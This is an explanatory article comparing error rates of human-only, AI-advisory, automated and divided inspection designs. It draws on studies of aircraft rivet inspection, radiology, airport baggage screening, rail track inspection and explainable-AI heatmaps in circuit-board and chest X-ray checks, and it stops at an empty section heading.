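# Human, AI-assisted and fully automated inspection: how their errors compare

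## The inspection task, the designs and how errors are measured

Inspection means examining an item to decide whether it is acceptable. The item may be a bearing on a production line, a suitcase in an X-ray machine, a chest scan, a stretch of railway track or a benefit claim. People have done most of this work by eye, and they make a lot of mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for all but the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, a figure that goes back to work published in 1975. Cameras and software have since taken over part of the job in many places and all of it in some.

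Whoever runs an inspection can therefore have people do it alone, have a machine advise them, let the machine decide, or send some cases to the machine and the rest to people. Each arrangement lets some bad items through and stops some good ones. Comparing the arrangements requires a model of the task and a few measures of error, and the measures are easy to misread.

### Search, then decision

The standard model of inspection has two steps. The inspector first searches the item until they notice a possible defect or further searching no longer seems worthwhile. If they notice a possible defect, they then decide whether it is a real one.

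The search fails when the inspector doesn't notice a crack, and the decision fails when the inspector notices a mark but misjudges it, taking a crack for a scratch or a scratch for a crack. A miss (a defect passed as acceptable) can therefore come from either step, but a false alarm (an acceptable item flagged or rejected) comes only from the decision, because the inspector must already have noticed something.

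The US Federal Aviation Administration funded an unusually close study of the two steps, search and decision, published as *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar with a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. One task was to find cracks growing out from under rivet heads, and the researchers knew where all the cracks were. They filmed the inspectors and counted the search of a rivet as finished if the inspector moved on without pausing. They treated a clear pause, with the flashlight or the head moving for another view, as the start of a decision.

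On the eleven usable sets of tapes, the inspectors located only 44% to 69% of the visible cracks. Their decisions varied far more. Two of them called every crack they had stopped at and raised no false alarms. The weakest inspector located 49%, about as many as several colleagues, but then called fewer than half of those. Search training alone would not have cured that. (Many of the cracks were smaller than airlines count on finding by eye, so the rates do not measure danger to passengers.)

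In radiology, eye tracking allows missed findings to be classified more finely. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for nodules on chest X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how missed nodules were classified. A nodule the radiologist never looked at was a search error, one looked at for under 600 milliseconds was a recognition error, and one looked at for longer but not reported was a decision error. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the result as roughly 30% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

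Radiologists who classify errors afterwards get a different split. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they attribute 60% to 80% of errors to perception, where the reader failed to identify something visible in retrospect. Part of the gap probably comes from method, because a reviewer with only the image and the report cannot tell whether the reader never looked at a nodule or looked at it and dismissed it. But the split also varies with the task, so no single ratio of search failures to decision failures carries over from one trade to another. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, for example, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports almost no search errors.

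Airport screening fits the two-step model fairly well. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger gave 416 airport screeners 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a bomb, and plotted the chance of a correct detection against time. The curve rises at first because longer searching finds more bombs. It then flattens at a level that reflects the decision step, because extra time does not help a screener who cannot recognise a bomb. The fit was good on average (r² above 0.8), and screeners who had trained on a computer program were faster at both steps when they caught a bomb.

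A machine can also take over one of the two steps, search or decision, and leave the other to a person. *Evaluation of best system performance* (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003) compared human inspection with a system in which the computer searched and the person decided, and with one in which the two shared both steps. The shared system did best, using the machine vision available in 2003. In baggage screening, as See and colleagues point out, automation can support the error-prone search while the screener keeps the final decision, but any weakness in human judgement then has a greater effect.

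### Four designs

Three facts separate the designs: who sees the item, who decides, and who can reverse the decision.

| Design | Who sees the item | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | A person | That person | A second inspector or a supervisor, if the item comes back |
| Advisory | A machine and a person | The person, after seeing the machine's verdict, score or highlighted area | The person can override the machine on the spot; a later reviewer can correct the person |
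| Automated | A machine | The machine | Nobody before the verdict takes effect; afterwards an auditor, a customer or an appeal body |
| Divided | Usually a machine sees everything and a person sees the cases that a rule passes on | The machine for its share, people for theirs | People on their own share; on the machine's share, only someone who looks later |

The labels given to real systems do not always match those in the table. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students screen simulated subway baggage. In one mode, the software marked each image "Danger" or "Safe" and the student looked at every image, which is an advisory design. In another, the software hid the images it judged safe and the student rechecked only the flagged ones. Zhou calls this "automated decision", but the table classes it as a divided design because the software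 alone clears some bags and a person decides on the rest. At the highest of three reliability levels, the hidden set could be expected to contain three forbidden items in every 100 images, which students could not find because they never saw the hidden images.

An automated line is still automated if a person supervises it and makes occasional spot checks, because the machine's verdict takes effect on nearly every item without anyone looking. In an advisory design, if the inspector looks only where the machine has flagged something, the machine has in effect cleared the rest of the image. When people accept the machine's verdict, or the absence of a flag, instead of checking for themselves, this is known as automation bias, and it can make an advisory design behave like an automated one.

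### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

An inspector can find a defect (a hit), overlook it (a miss), flag a sound item (a false alarm) or correctly pass one. Quality engineers call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error, and *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) uses these terms.

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real defects that the inspector finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the inspector flags. Both are needed to judge an inspector, since one who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See tested 82 inspectors on components for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones.

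Signal detection theory separates two things that a hit rate mixes together. In the version that *Beyond detection rate* sets out, every item produces some amount of evidence that it is defective. Defective items produce more on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The inspector flags an item when the evidence passes a certain point, the decision threshold. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. How far apart the distributions lie is a separate matter, and the measure of it is discriminability:

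d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the inspector flags sound and defective items at the same rate. See's weapons inspectors had a d′ of about 1.4.

Two of the airline inspectors show why the separation is useful. Of 117 cracks, the first found 73 and the second found 69, but the first made 40 false calls and the second made 2. The FAA researchers suggested that inspectors were applying different decision criteria. If that were the only difference between these two, the first inspector's lower threshold should have led to more than four extra detections. A rough calculation from the counts gives a d′ of about 1.6 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the second was also much better at telling cracked rivets from sound ones.

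Prevalence is the share of inspected items that are defective. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are really defective. It falls sharply when prevalence is low, because even a small false-alarm rate then applies to a very large number of sound items. If the weapons inspectors checked a batch in which 1% of parts were defective (an assumed figure), about 98 of every 100 parts they rejected would be good.

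Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines misses and false alarms and depends on how many images contain a target. One of the systems that Zhou simulated was "70% reliable". With forbidden items in 30 images out of 100, it found 21 of them and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 70 images. A system that declared every bag safe would also be right 70% of the time. In radiology, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice. Most patients in ordinary practice have nothing to find, so much of the difference comes from the mix of films.

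### An invented example

The figures below are made up. Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 100 are defective, a prevalence of 1%. A person inspects them with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A machine inspects the same items with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. The last column shows what happens if everything goes through unchecked.

| Invented figures | Person | Machine | No inspection |
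|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 792 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 10% | none flagged |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.69 | none |

Inspecting nothing gives the highest accuracy. The person has the highest positive predictive value and the machine has the highest hit rate and d′, but none of these measures is enough to decide which to use.

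The machine finds ten more defects than the person but raises 297 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 30 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the price of a second look, and a miss costs 100, the person's errors cost 2,495 units in total and the machine's cost 1,792. If a miss costs 10 units, the totals are 695 and 892, and the person is the better choice. If a miss costs less than about 6 units, inspection by either costs more than it saves.

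The ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false call varies enormously between real inspection tasks. The airline inspectors often said they would check a suspect rivet with an eddy-current instrument, which detects cracks electrically, so many of their false calls would have led to a quick test rather than a needless repair. A missed bomb, however, could kill everyone on a plane. Anyone who ranks designs without considering this ratio is implicitly assuming a value for it.

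The comparison above also assumes that both thresholds are fixed, but they can be adjusted. On the simplest form of the theory, if a machine with a d′ of 2.69 were adjusted so that its hit rate fell to the person's 80%, it would raise only about 320 false alarms, compared with the person's 495. It would then perform better than the person whatever the relative costs of misses and false alarms. A fair trial therefore needs to report performance at several thresholds, or at least explain why the machine's threshold was chosen.

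The best place for the threshold follows from prevalence and costs together, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out. If correct verdicts cost nothing, an inspector should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one, where

β = (sound items ÷ defective items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

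In the invented example, sound items outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. A miss would have to be 99 times as serious as a false alarm for β to equal 1, which would put the best threshold midway between the two distributions. If misses are less serious than that, the inspector should require stronger evidence before calling an item defective.

People follow this rule only loosely. Chi and Drury (1998) had ten subjects accept or reject computer-drawn chips under different defect rates and payoffs. The best-fitting model had to allow for "sluggish beta", the habit of moving the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), another ten subjects did a task that required both search and decision. They responded to odds and costs but often fell back on cruder rules, such as rejecting everything suspicious they found. Software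 keeps to whatever threshold its owner sets, which helps if that threshold is well chosen.

A small difference in d′ is weak evidence because the formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Embrey (1976) tested the theory on people inspecting photographs of nuclear particles and found that a version with unequal widths fitted the data. If the widths are unequal, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, so a difference like 2.49 against 2.69 could come from the thresholds alone.

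### Scattered, repeated and undiscovered errors

Two inspectors with the same error rates can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the person's 20 misses in the invented example come from scattered, momentary lapses. A second, independent look with the same hit rate would find 16 of them. That figure is optimistic, because detection tends to fall with each round of reinspection, according to the 1993 paper on pairing people with machine vision. The rule for combining the two verdicts also affects the number of false alarms. Suppose instead that the machine's 10 misses are all the same kind of hairline crack from the same supplier. Running the same software over the same images again would find none of them, and next month's delivery would bring more.

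Human error varies a good deal. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a 1959 study in which radiologists disagreed with one another on 30% of cases and, when they reread the films, with their own first readings on 20%. But people can also repeat an error. At the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, a crack grew for 12 years in a tube that passes through the lid of the reactor vessel. The ultrasonic recordings showed the crack, but analysts took the signal for a harmless feature of the tube's shape because they did not believe that a crack could start on the inner surface. They also compared each scan only with the previous one, which hid the growth. Nobody caught the error until the lid leaked in 2018.

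The last part of an error profile is whether the errors would be discovered. False alarms tend to be, because someone strips down the rejected part or opens the bag and finds nothing wrong. A missed defect passes with the good items, so an inspector or machine that misses many can look excellent until something fails. Even in a formal study, someone must first establish the correct answers. Radiologists usually do this by expert opinion, and *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports error rates in academic settings from 13% to 90%, depending on the conditions and on what counts as an error.

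Whichever design is used, a stored record of the inspection helps reviewers find missed flaws later. At the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina, tired analysts in a cramped and noisy workspace missed a flaw of about a quarter of an inch in 2012, and reviewers found it in the stored data the following year. An airline inspector who checks a rivet with a flashlight leaves no data to review. FAA researchers could count the cracks that inspectors never noticed only because the researchers had used cameras and already knew where the cracks were.

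## The case for leaving inspection to people

People who favour human-only inspection rarely claim that inspectors are accurate. See and colleagues consider people vital to inspection despite high error rates. Some of their examples come from work that has changed little in decades. At the Pantex Plant, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, inspectors check cables, critical components and tools before each use. The volumes are low, so an automated system might never repay its cost. At a related site in Kansas City, automated optical inspection had improved the checking of flat parts by 2017 but was not yet good enough for three-dimensional ones.

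The case for human inspection is stronger when it rests on abilities that even a good machine may lack. Arguments based on cost or the current state of the machinery weaken as machines improve.

### What a person brings to the decision

Most inspection software detects the kinds of defect its makers specified or trained it on. A person who knows what a part is for can also notice something odd that nobody anticipated. Track inspectors make a version of this argument in The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Lance Marston, who inspects track for the railroad Norfolk Southern, says automated systems excel at finding some faults that are hard to see, such as rails that have spread too far apart. But over two-thirds of the problems that inspectors learn to look for, including broken rails, are ones the systems aren't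 designed to detect. Both the unions and the railroads' trade group, which wants more automation, give that figure, so it probably doesn't just reflect the unions' interests. It shows that inspectors look for more kinds of problem, but not that they notice problems they weren't trained to find.

People can also use information that the machine never received. A track inspector can stop the truck, get out and walk. Screeners at an airport checkpoint see the passengers as well as the X-ray images, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, point out. (Screeners lose that advantage when an airport moves them to a remote room, as some now do.)

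Supporters of human inspection also point to the skill needed to judge borderline cases. *Quality control in the optical industry* (2023) describes how lens inspectors who find a flaw must judge it against a tolerance that sometimes changes. This judgement is partly subjective and a source of inconsistency, and some inspectors find it stressful.

An inspector can explain a rejection to the supplier or traveller it affects, and a supervisor can check the explanation. The explanation may be wrong, as it was at the Palisades nuclear plant, but colleagues who hear it can correct the belief behind it.

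An inspector who works without automation has no machine verdict to follow, so automation bias cannot arise. See and colleagues add that automating the search can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor, whose attention is more likely to fade. Daily practice may also preserve skills that people lose when software does the searching.

In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (Drury and Sinclair, 1983), inspectors examined 162 metal cylinders, then a prototype inspection device examined the same ones. For each of four types of fault, the researchers plotted the device's hit rate against its false-alarm rate across a range of thresholds and compared each inspector with the resulting curve. This makes the comparison fair to the device, because it isn't judged at a single threshold.

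The inspectors did significantly better than the device. It could locate most of the faults, but it was less consistent than the inspectors at telling acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, a decision that supporters of human inspection would expect people to make better. However, the device was a prototype from more than forty years ago, and Drury himself later wrote that neither unaided people nor full automation had been effective at the task.

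### Attention over a long watch

Judi See reviewed the research on human inspection for Sandia National Laboratories in 2012. A summary she later published with colleagues lists 40 factors that affect inspectors, including lighting, noise, incentives, isolation and the defect rate. Even in very simple accept-or-reject tasks, people make at least one error in a thousand. In penetrant testing, where inspectors use a liquid to look for surface cracks, studies have found detection rates of only around 50%. See and colleagues also report that misses are much more common than false alarms in manufacturing, though the weapons inspectors See studied were more likely to reject a good part than to pass a defective one.

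The best-known human weakness is the decline of attention over time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) summarises laboratory research on it going back to the 1940s. After 15 to 20 minutes of watching a screen for rare, simple signals, people often catch fewer of them, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, which points to a real loss in their ability to tell signals from non-signals. Some psychologists blame monotony, but the theory that sustained effort drains a limited mental resource has more support.

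The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a 10-minute break or move to another post. Buser thinks the rule probably comes from the vigilance experiments rather than from any study of baggage screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in the classic experiments vanishes, whereas a scan or X-ray image stays on the screen until the inspector moves on. A screener whose mind wanders for a few seconds can therefore look again.

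Buser and her colleagues tested the rule on 71 professional screeners, who each completed a one-hour test twice. One group took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection didn't decline in either group, and breaks didn't affect it, but the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. The test was undemanding because threats appeared in at least one image in eight, far more often than at a real checkpoint.

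A four-month trial at a European airport came closer to normal work. Screeners in a remote room could continue for up to 60 minutes, and the researchers analysed about 250,000 of their images. The hit rate fell with time only when screeners handled many images per minute. Screeners also decided faster as a session went on and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search, so Buser suspects they were raising their decision thresholds to save effort. But screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and the average session lasted about 35 minutes. Data from the later minutes therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, which may have hidden some decline.

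Buser suggests that baggage screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection in general. Limiting the time between breaks is cheap and spares inspectors some strain, but there is little evidence that it prevents many misses in baggage screening. The number of images a screener must clear per minute seems to matter more.

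### Rare defects

Inspectors also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, even if the inspectors are fully alert. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards and mammograms.

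Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were slips of the hand, made because people had got used to pressing "no target" and pressed it too quickly. When the experimenters let people correct their last response, they caught many of their mistakes. That explanation works for easy searches but not for all searches. Wolfe and colleagues later forced people to respond more slowly in a baggage-like task, and the effect persisted.

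*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's decision thresholds rose by a very large 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Raising the threshold is partly the right response, because the best threshold depends on prevalence, but it does harm when a miss would be disastrous, as with a bomb. Discriminability (d′) seems to hold up, which is somewhat reassuring because a shifted threshold should be easier to correct than a reduced ability to detect threats. But Buser's screeners appeared to have a higher d′ when threats were rare, probably because the two bell curves have unequal widths. If the same is true of other searches, there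 could be a small real loss even where d′ stays level.

The laboratory figures may not apply directly to real inspection work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people received feedback after every image, nearly all of which confirms that there was nothing to find. Inspectors seldom get such feedback, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect. The biggest shifts also came from small studies, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. On the other hand, the effect grows as targets get rarer, and few experiments went below 1% prevalence, where much real screening takes place.

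Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from an airport-screening game to study searches for very rare items. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

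This is a problem for the argument that people recognise defects nobody specified, because such defects are usually very rare and people miss the rarest targets most often. The game is not conclusive, since its players were looking for known items and a strange object might attract attention because it is strange. But anyone who relies on human inspectors to catch unexpected defects needs evidence that they do so when those defects appear once in several thousand items.

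### Inserted test images

Airports counter the effect with threat image projection, which makes threats seem more common. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into roughly 1% to 4% of real bag images and immediately tells the screener whether they caught the fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 test images with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets they found, without noticeably raising false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets and an eye tracker, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked sooner at letters that resembled the most frequently inserted target, but they didn't examine more letters overall.

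The main limitation is that students whose test images all contained a T became better at finding Ts but no better at finding the other target, an O. Test images of familiar pistols may therefore do little to help inspectors find a new design of bomb. False alarms may also be a bigger problem in other tasks, since the letter task had hardly any to begin with. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies in a more realistic search, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, those bursts also increased false alarms.

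### Differences between inspectors

Test images also provide a record of how each screener performs, and screeners differ widely. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months. One never raised an alarm on a bag without a test image, while another did so on 19% of such bags. In the airport trial that Buser describes, differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while the time on task, the workload, the hour and the day of the study together explained under 2%.

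Nobody has found a reliable way to select good inspectors in advance. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, led seven studies with more than 1,000 US airport screeners and tried measures of intelligence, spatial reasoning and eyesight. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986), 18 industrial quality-control staff did no better than 48 students. When ultrasonic examiners in the power industry retook their test for finding a type of corrosion crack, 57% passed on average, according to EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008).

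Employers can still measure inspectors on the job if they collect enough data. Hofer and Schwaninger found screeners' scores on cabin-baggage test images too unreliable for judging individuals, probably because the images were so easy that nearly everyone did well. Scores from a harder set, used for checked luggage, were far more reliable. Buser later analysed 1.2 million test images from one airport and concluded that about 100 per screener roughly indicate ability, but that more are needed if a poor score has consequences.

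Screeners who caught more test images were also more likely to catch the real objects that testers tried to smuggle through in covert tests. Screeners overall found 79.5% of those objects. They have done much worse in covert tests elsewhere, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 95%. The tests surely differed in difficulty, so neither figure describes screeners in general.

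### A second inspector

If inspectors differ, a second one should catch some of the first one's misses. But if the second inspector sees only the items the first has passed, that inspector will probably miss a larger share of the defects, because defects are much rarer among those items. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* calls this the fault rate effect. In the invented example from the previous section, defects fall from one item in 100 before the first inspection to only about one in 470 after it.

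Having both inspectors examine everything avoids that problem but takes twice the labour. It also helps only to the extent that they miss different items, and both may overlook the same faint crack. Experimental results are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Double reading is well established for mammograms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening. A second inspector is therefore a reasonable remedy where a miss has serious consequences.

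### Time and workload

A second inspector or a set of test images won't help much if people lack the time to look. Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, found that performance improved with viewing time and was better when people searched for one type of flaw instead of three. Inspectors who set their own pace did better overall, but the advantage disappeared when the machine-paced group had enough time. See and colleagues warn, however, that too much time leads to false alarms.

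A railway accident in Montana shows how workload can undermine a human inspection. On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed near Joplin, killing three people and injuring 49. Two days earlier, a track inspector for the railroad BNSF had driven over the site and noted some irregularities, but he hadn't stopped to examine them. He worked 16 hours that day and covered 127 miles of track. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US accidents, called this "an excessive amount" and concluded that he had probably lacked the time to stop. The NTSB thought an inspection on foot would likely have revealed the defects, but nobody had reported doing one on that stretch for nearly a year.

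Both sides can cite this case. The inspector noticed that something was wrong, and he could have gathered the information he was missing by getting out of his truck. But a human-only design that relies on people getting out to look works only to the extent that their schedule gives them time to do it.

The obvious remedy is to limit how much track each inspector covers. Before the accident, the NTSB had urged the Federal Railroad Administration to regulate workloads, but the agency had not done so. By late 2025, it had fully implemented five of the 81 safety recommendations it received from the NTSB between 2015 and 2024, The Independent reports. That December, it let railroads that use automated inspection halve their weekly visual checks. Christie Lee, who has inspected track for BNSF for two decades, says that three inspectors used to cover about 70 miles in her territory and that two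 now cover more than 90.

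## The case for a machine that advises and a person who decides

Supporters of advisory designs accept much of the case for human inspectors but want software to help with tasks that people do badly, such as searching for rare defects on a tight schedule. Software examines every image in full and, as Zhou notes of baggage screening, does not tire. A person can then apply knowledge the software lacks, such as what a part is for, and stop a bad verdict before it takes effect.

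Better software does not remove the need for that safeguard. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, note that image classifiers now match or surpass people at some tasks but still make surprising mistakes on tasks people find trivial. Dust or a change in lighting can also cause errors in a system that normally works well, and an inspector may see the cause at once.

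The argument depends on the inspector being able to tell good advice from bad. An inspector who accepts every verdict makes the same errors as the machine, and one who rejects too many correct verdicts does worse than the machine alone.

Many studies that seem to support advisory designs don't test whether a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. In the 2003 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, sharing search and decision with a computer beat human inspection, but the abstract lists no machine-only condition. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, has the same limitation. Of the 87 comparisons it counts between people working alone and people working with AI, 76 favoured working with AI.

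Jiang and colleagues also varied how readily the computer flagged items, and a "risky" setting gave the most accurate results. If "risky" has its usual meaning in signal detection theory, the computer had a low threshold for flagging items. That would suit an advisory design, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice a defect the computer did not flag.

### Advice before or after the person looks

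The software can show its result before inspectors look at the item, while they look, or only after they have recorded their own. Early advice saves time because inspectors can start with the suspicious area. But it may affect where they look and how soon they stop, so the item no longer gets two independent inspections.

In the invented example from the first section, the person finds 80 of 100 defects and the machine finds 90. If their misses were unrelated, only 2 defects would escape both. An inspector who looked first and then checked the machine's flags could therefore find up to 98, while one who looked only at flagged items could find no more than 90. But the two together would flag about 1,250 sound items, which someone would have to sort through. The inspector would also have to examine every item in full, so the machine would save no labour.

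Giving the machine's advice after the inspector has reached a verdict also leaves a record of that first verdict, which an employer can use to count how often the machine corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. However, people may defend a verdict they have already given.

There is little direct evidence on which order works better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions software for detecting bleeding inside the skull, which performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists, but one type of scan is not enough to support a general rule. Until there is more evidence, late advice probably makes sense where a miss would be disastrous and there is time for a full human inspection, and early advice where there are too many items for that.

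### A yes/no alarm or a graded one

A yes/no alarm doesn't show the software's confidence level. Zhou's subway-screening experiment compared an alarm that showed only "Danger" or "Safe" with one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts. Both alarms drew a red box around any suspected item.

The extra labels can give a screener a better idea of how likely a bag is to contain a forbidden item. In Zhou's settings, when the simulated software was right 90% of the time, 79% of the bags that the yes/no alarm labelled "Danger" contained one. With the graded alarm, the figure was 89% for "Danger", 43% for "Warning", 22% for "Possible safe" and less than 2% for "Safe". A screener in a hurry could therefore concentrate on the uncertain cases.

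With the most reliable software, students using the graded alarm had a d′ of 1.87, while the software alone had a d′ of 2.56 and students with the yes/no alarm did about 11% better than the software. This is surprising because the graded alarm should be at least as useful as the yes/no alarm, since a screener can treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the ambiguous labels caused stress and confusion, and recommends graded alarms for less reliable software and yes/no alarms for more reliable software.

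That recommendation goes well beyond the evidence. Only six of the 18 students worked at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have pulled a group's average down. At the two lower levels, the difference between the alarms was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that graded alarms suit weaker software. Zhou also excluded a student because he was less accurate than the software. The comparison should have included him, and leaving him out makes the students look better relative to the software.

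Forbidden items were also far more common in the study, at 30% of bags, than at a real checkpoint. If 1% of bags contained one and the software's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a "Danger" label would be right about 8% of the time with the yes/no alarm and 16% with the graded one. Screeners who see that many false alarms may stop taking the label seriously. Grading could help by reserving the strongest label for the clearest cases, but a study of 18 students can't show whether it would.

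### A bare score or a highlighted area

Software can also show where it has found a problem. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps in an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, as they would in normal work.

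All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a software score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong, but not how often it was. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas where the software had detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores.

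The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound items correctly passed. With this mix of images, one miss lowers the score about as much as six false alarms. The table also covers a companion experiment with radiologists. The numbers of wrong verdicts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Person with score | Person with score and heatmap | Machine alone |
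|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Factory: wrong verdicts per 200 images | about 13 | about 3 | 5 |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: wrong verdicts per 50 images | about 14.5 | about 10.5 | 5 |

At the factory, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0; Senoner and colleagues), so the benefit is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The workers took about five seconds per image with or without a heatmap.

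The workers who saw only a score did worse than the machine because they overruled it too often when it was right. They followed 93.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 98.6% among the workers with heatmaps. The machine was right on 195 of the 200 images, so rejecting 6.5% of those verdicts produced about 13 errors per worker, when there were only five machine errors to fix. A worker who sees a low score but no location has to search the whole board, and may well pass it after finding nothing.

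Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the machine's wrong verdicts, 96.9% compared with 86.4% for the other workers. Each worker saw only five wrong verdicts, so these percentages are weak evidence of how people would handle a larger variety of machine errors.

Workers with heatmaps scored only 0.7 points higher on average than the machine alone, though 73% of them beat it. They found almost exactly the same share of defects as the machine, so the gain came from rejecting fewer sound boards. The experiment had no group working without advice, so it doesn't show whether a bare score is better or worse than no advice. Defects were also more common than in the workers' ordinary jobs.

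Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had for the factory workers. This suggests that the benefit depends less on expertise than on knowing where to look.

In the companion experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points. They reduced false alarms but did not change the share of lesions the radiologists found, which was already much higher than the machine's. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the machine's correct verdicts, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled slightly fewer of its wrong verdicts, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Each radiologist saw only five wrong verdicts, so the difference is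 about a third of an image per person.

The heatmaps thus seem to have made radiologists more willing to agree with the machine whether it was right or wrong, while making factory workers better at judging which it was. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A worker can compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with the same part of a faultless one. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, which is often the harder step.

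The radiologists with heatmaps made twice as many errors as the machine but missed fewer lesions. On these figures, they were the better choice if a missed lesion was more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of patients had a lesion and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 80 times as bad. The radiologists might still be the better choice then, since a false alarm may lead only to another scan, while a miss may delay treatment for cancer.

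### When the highlight is in the wrong place

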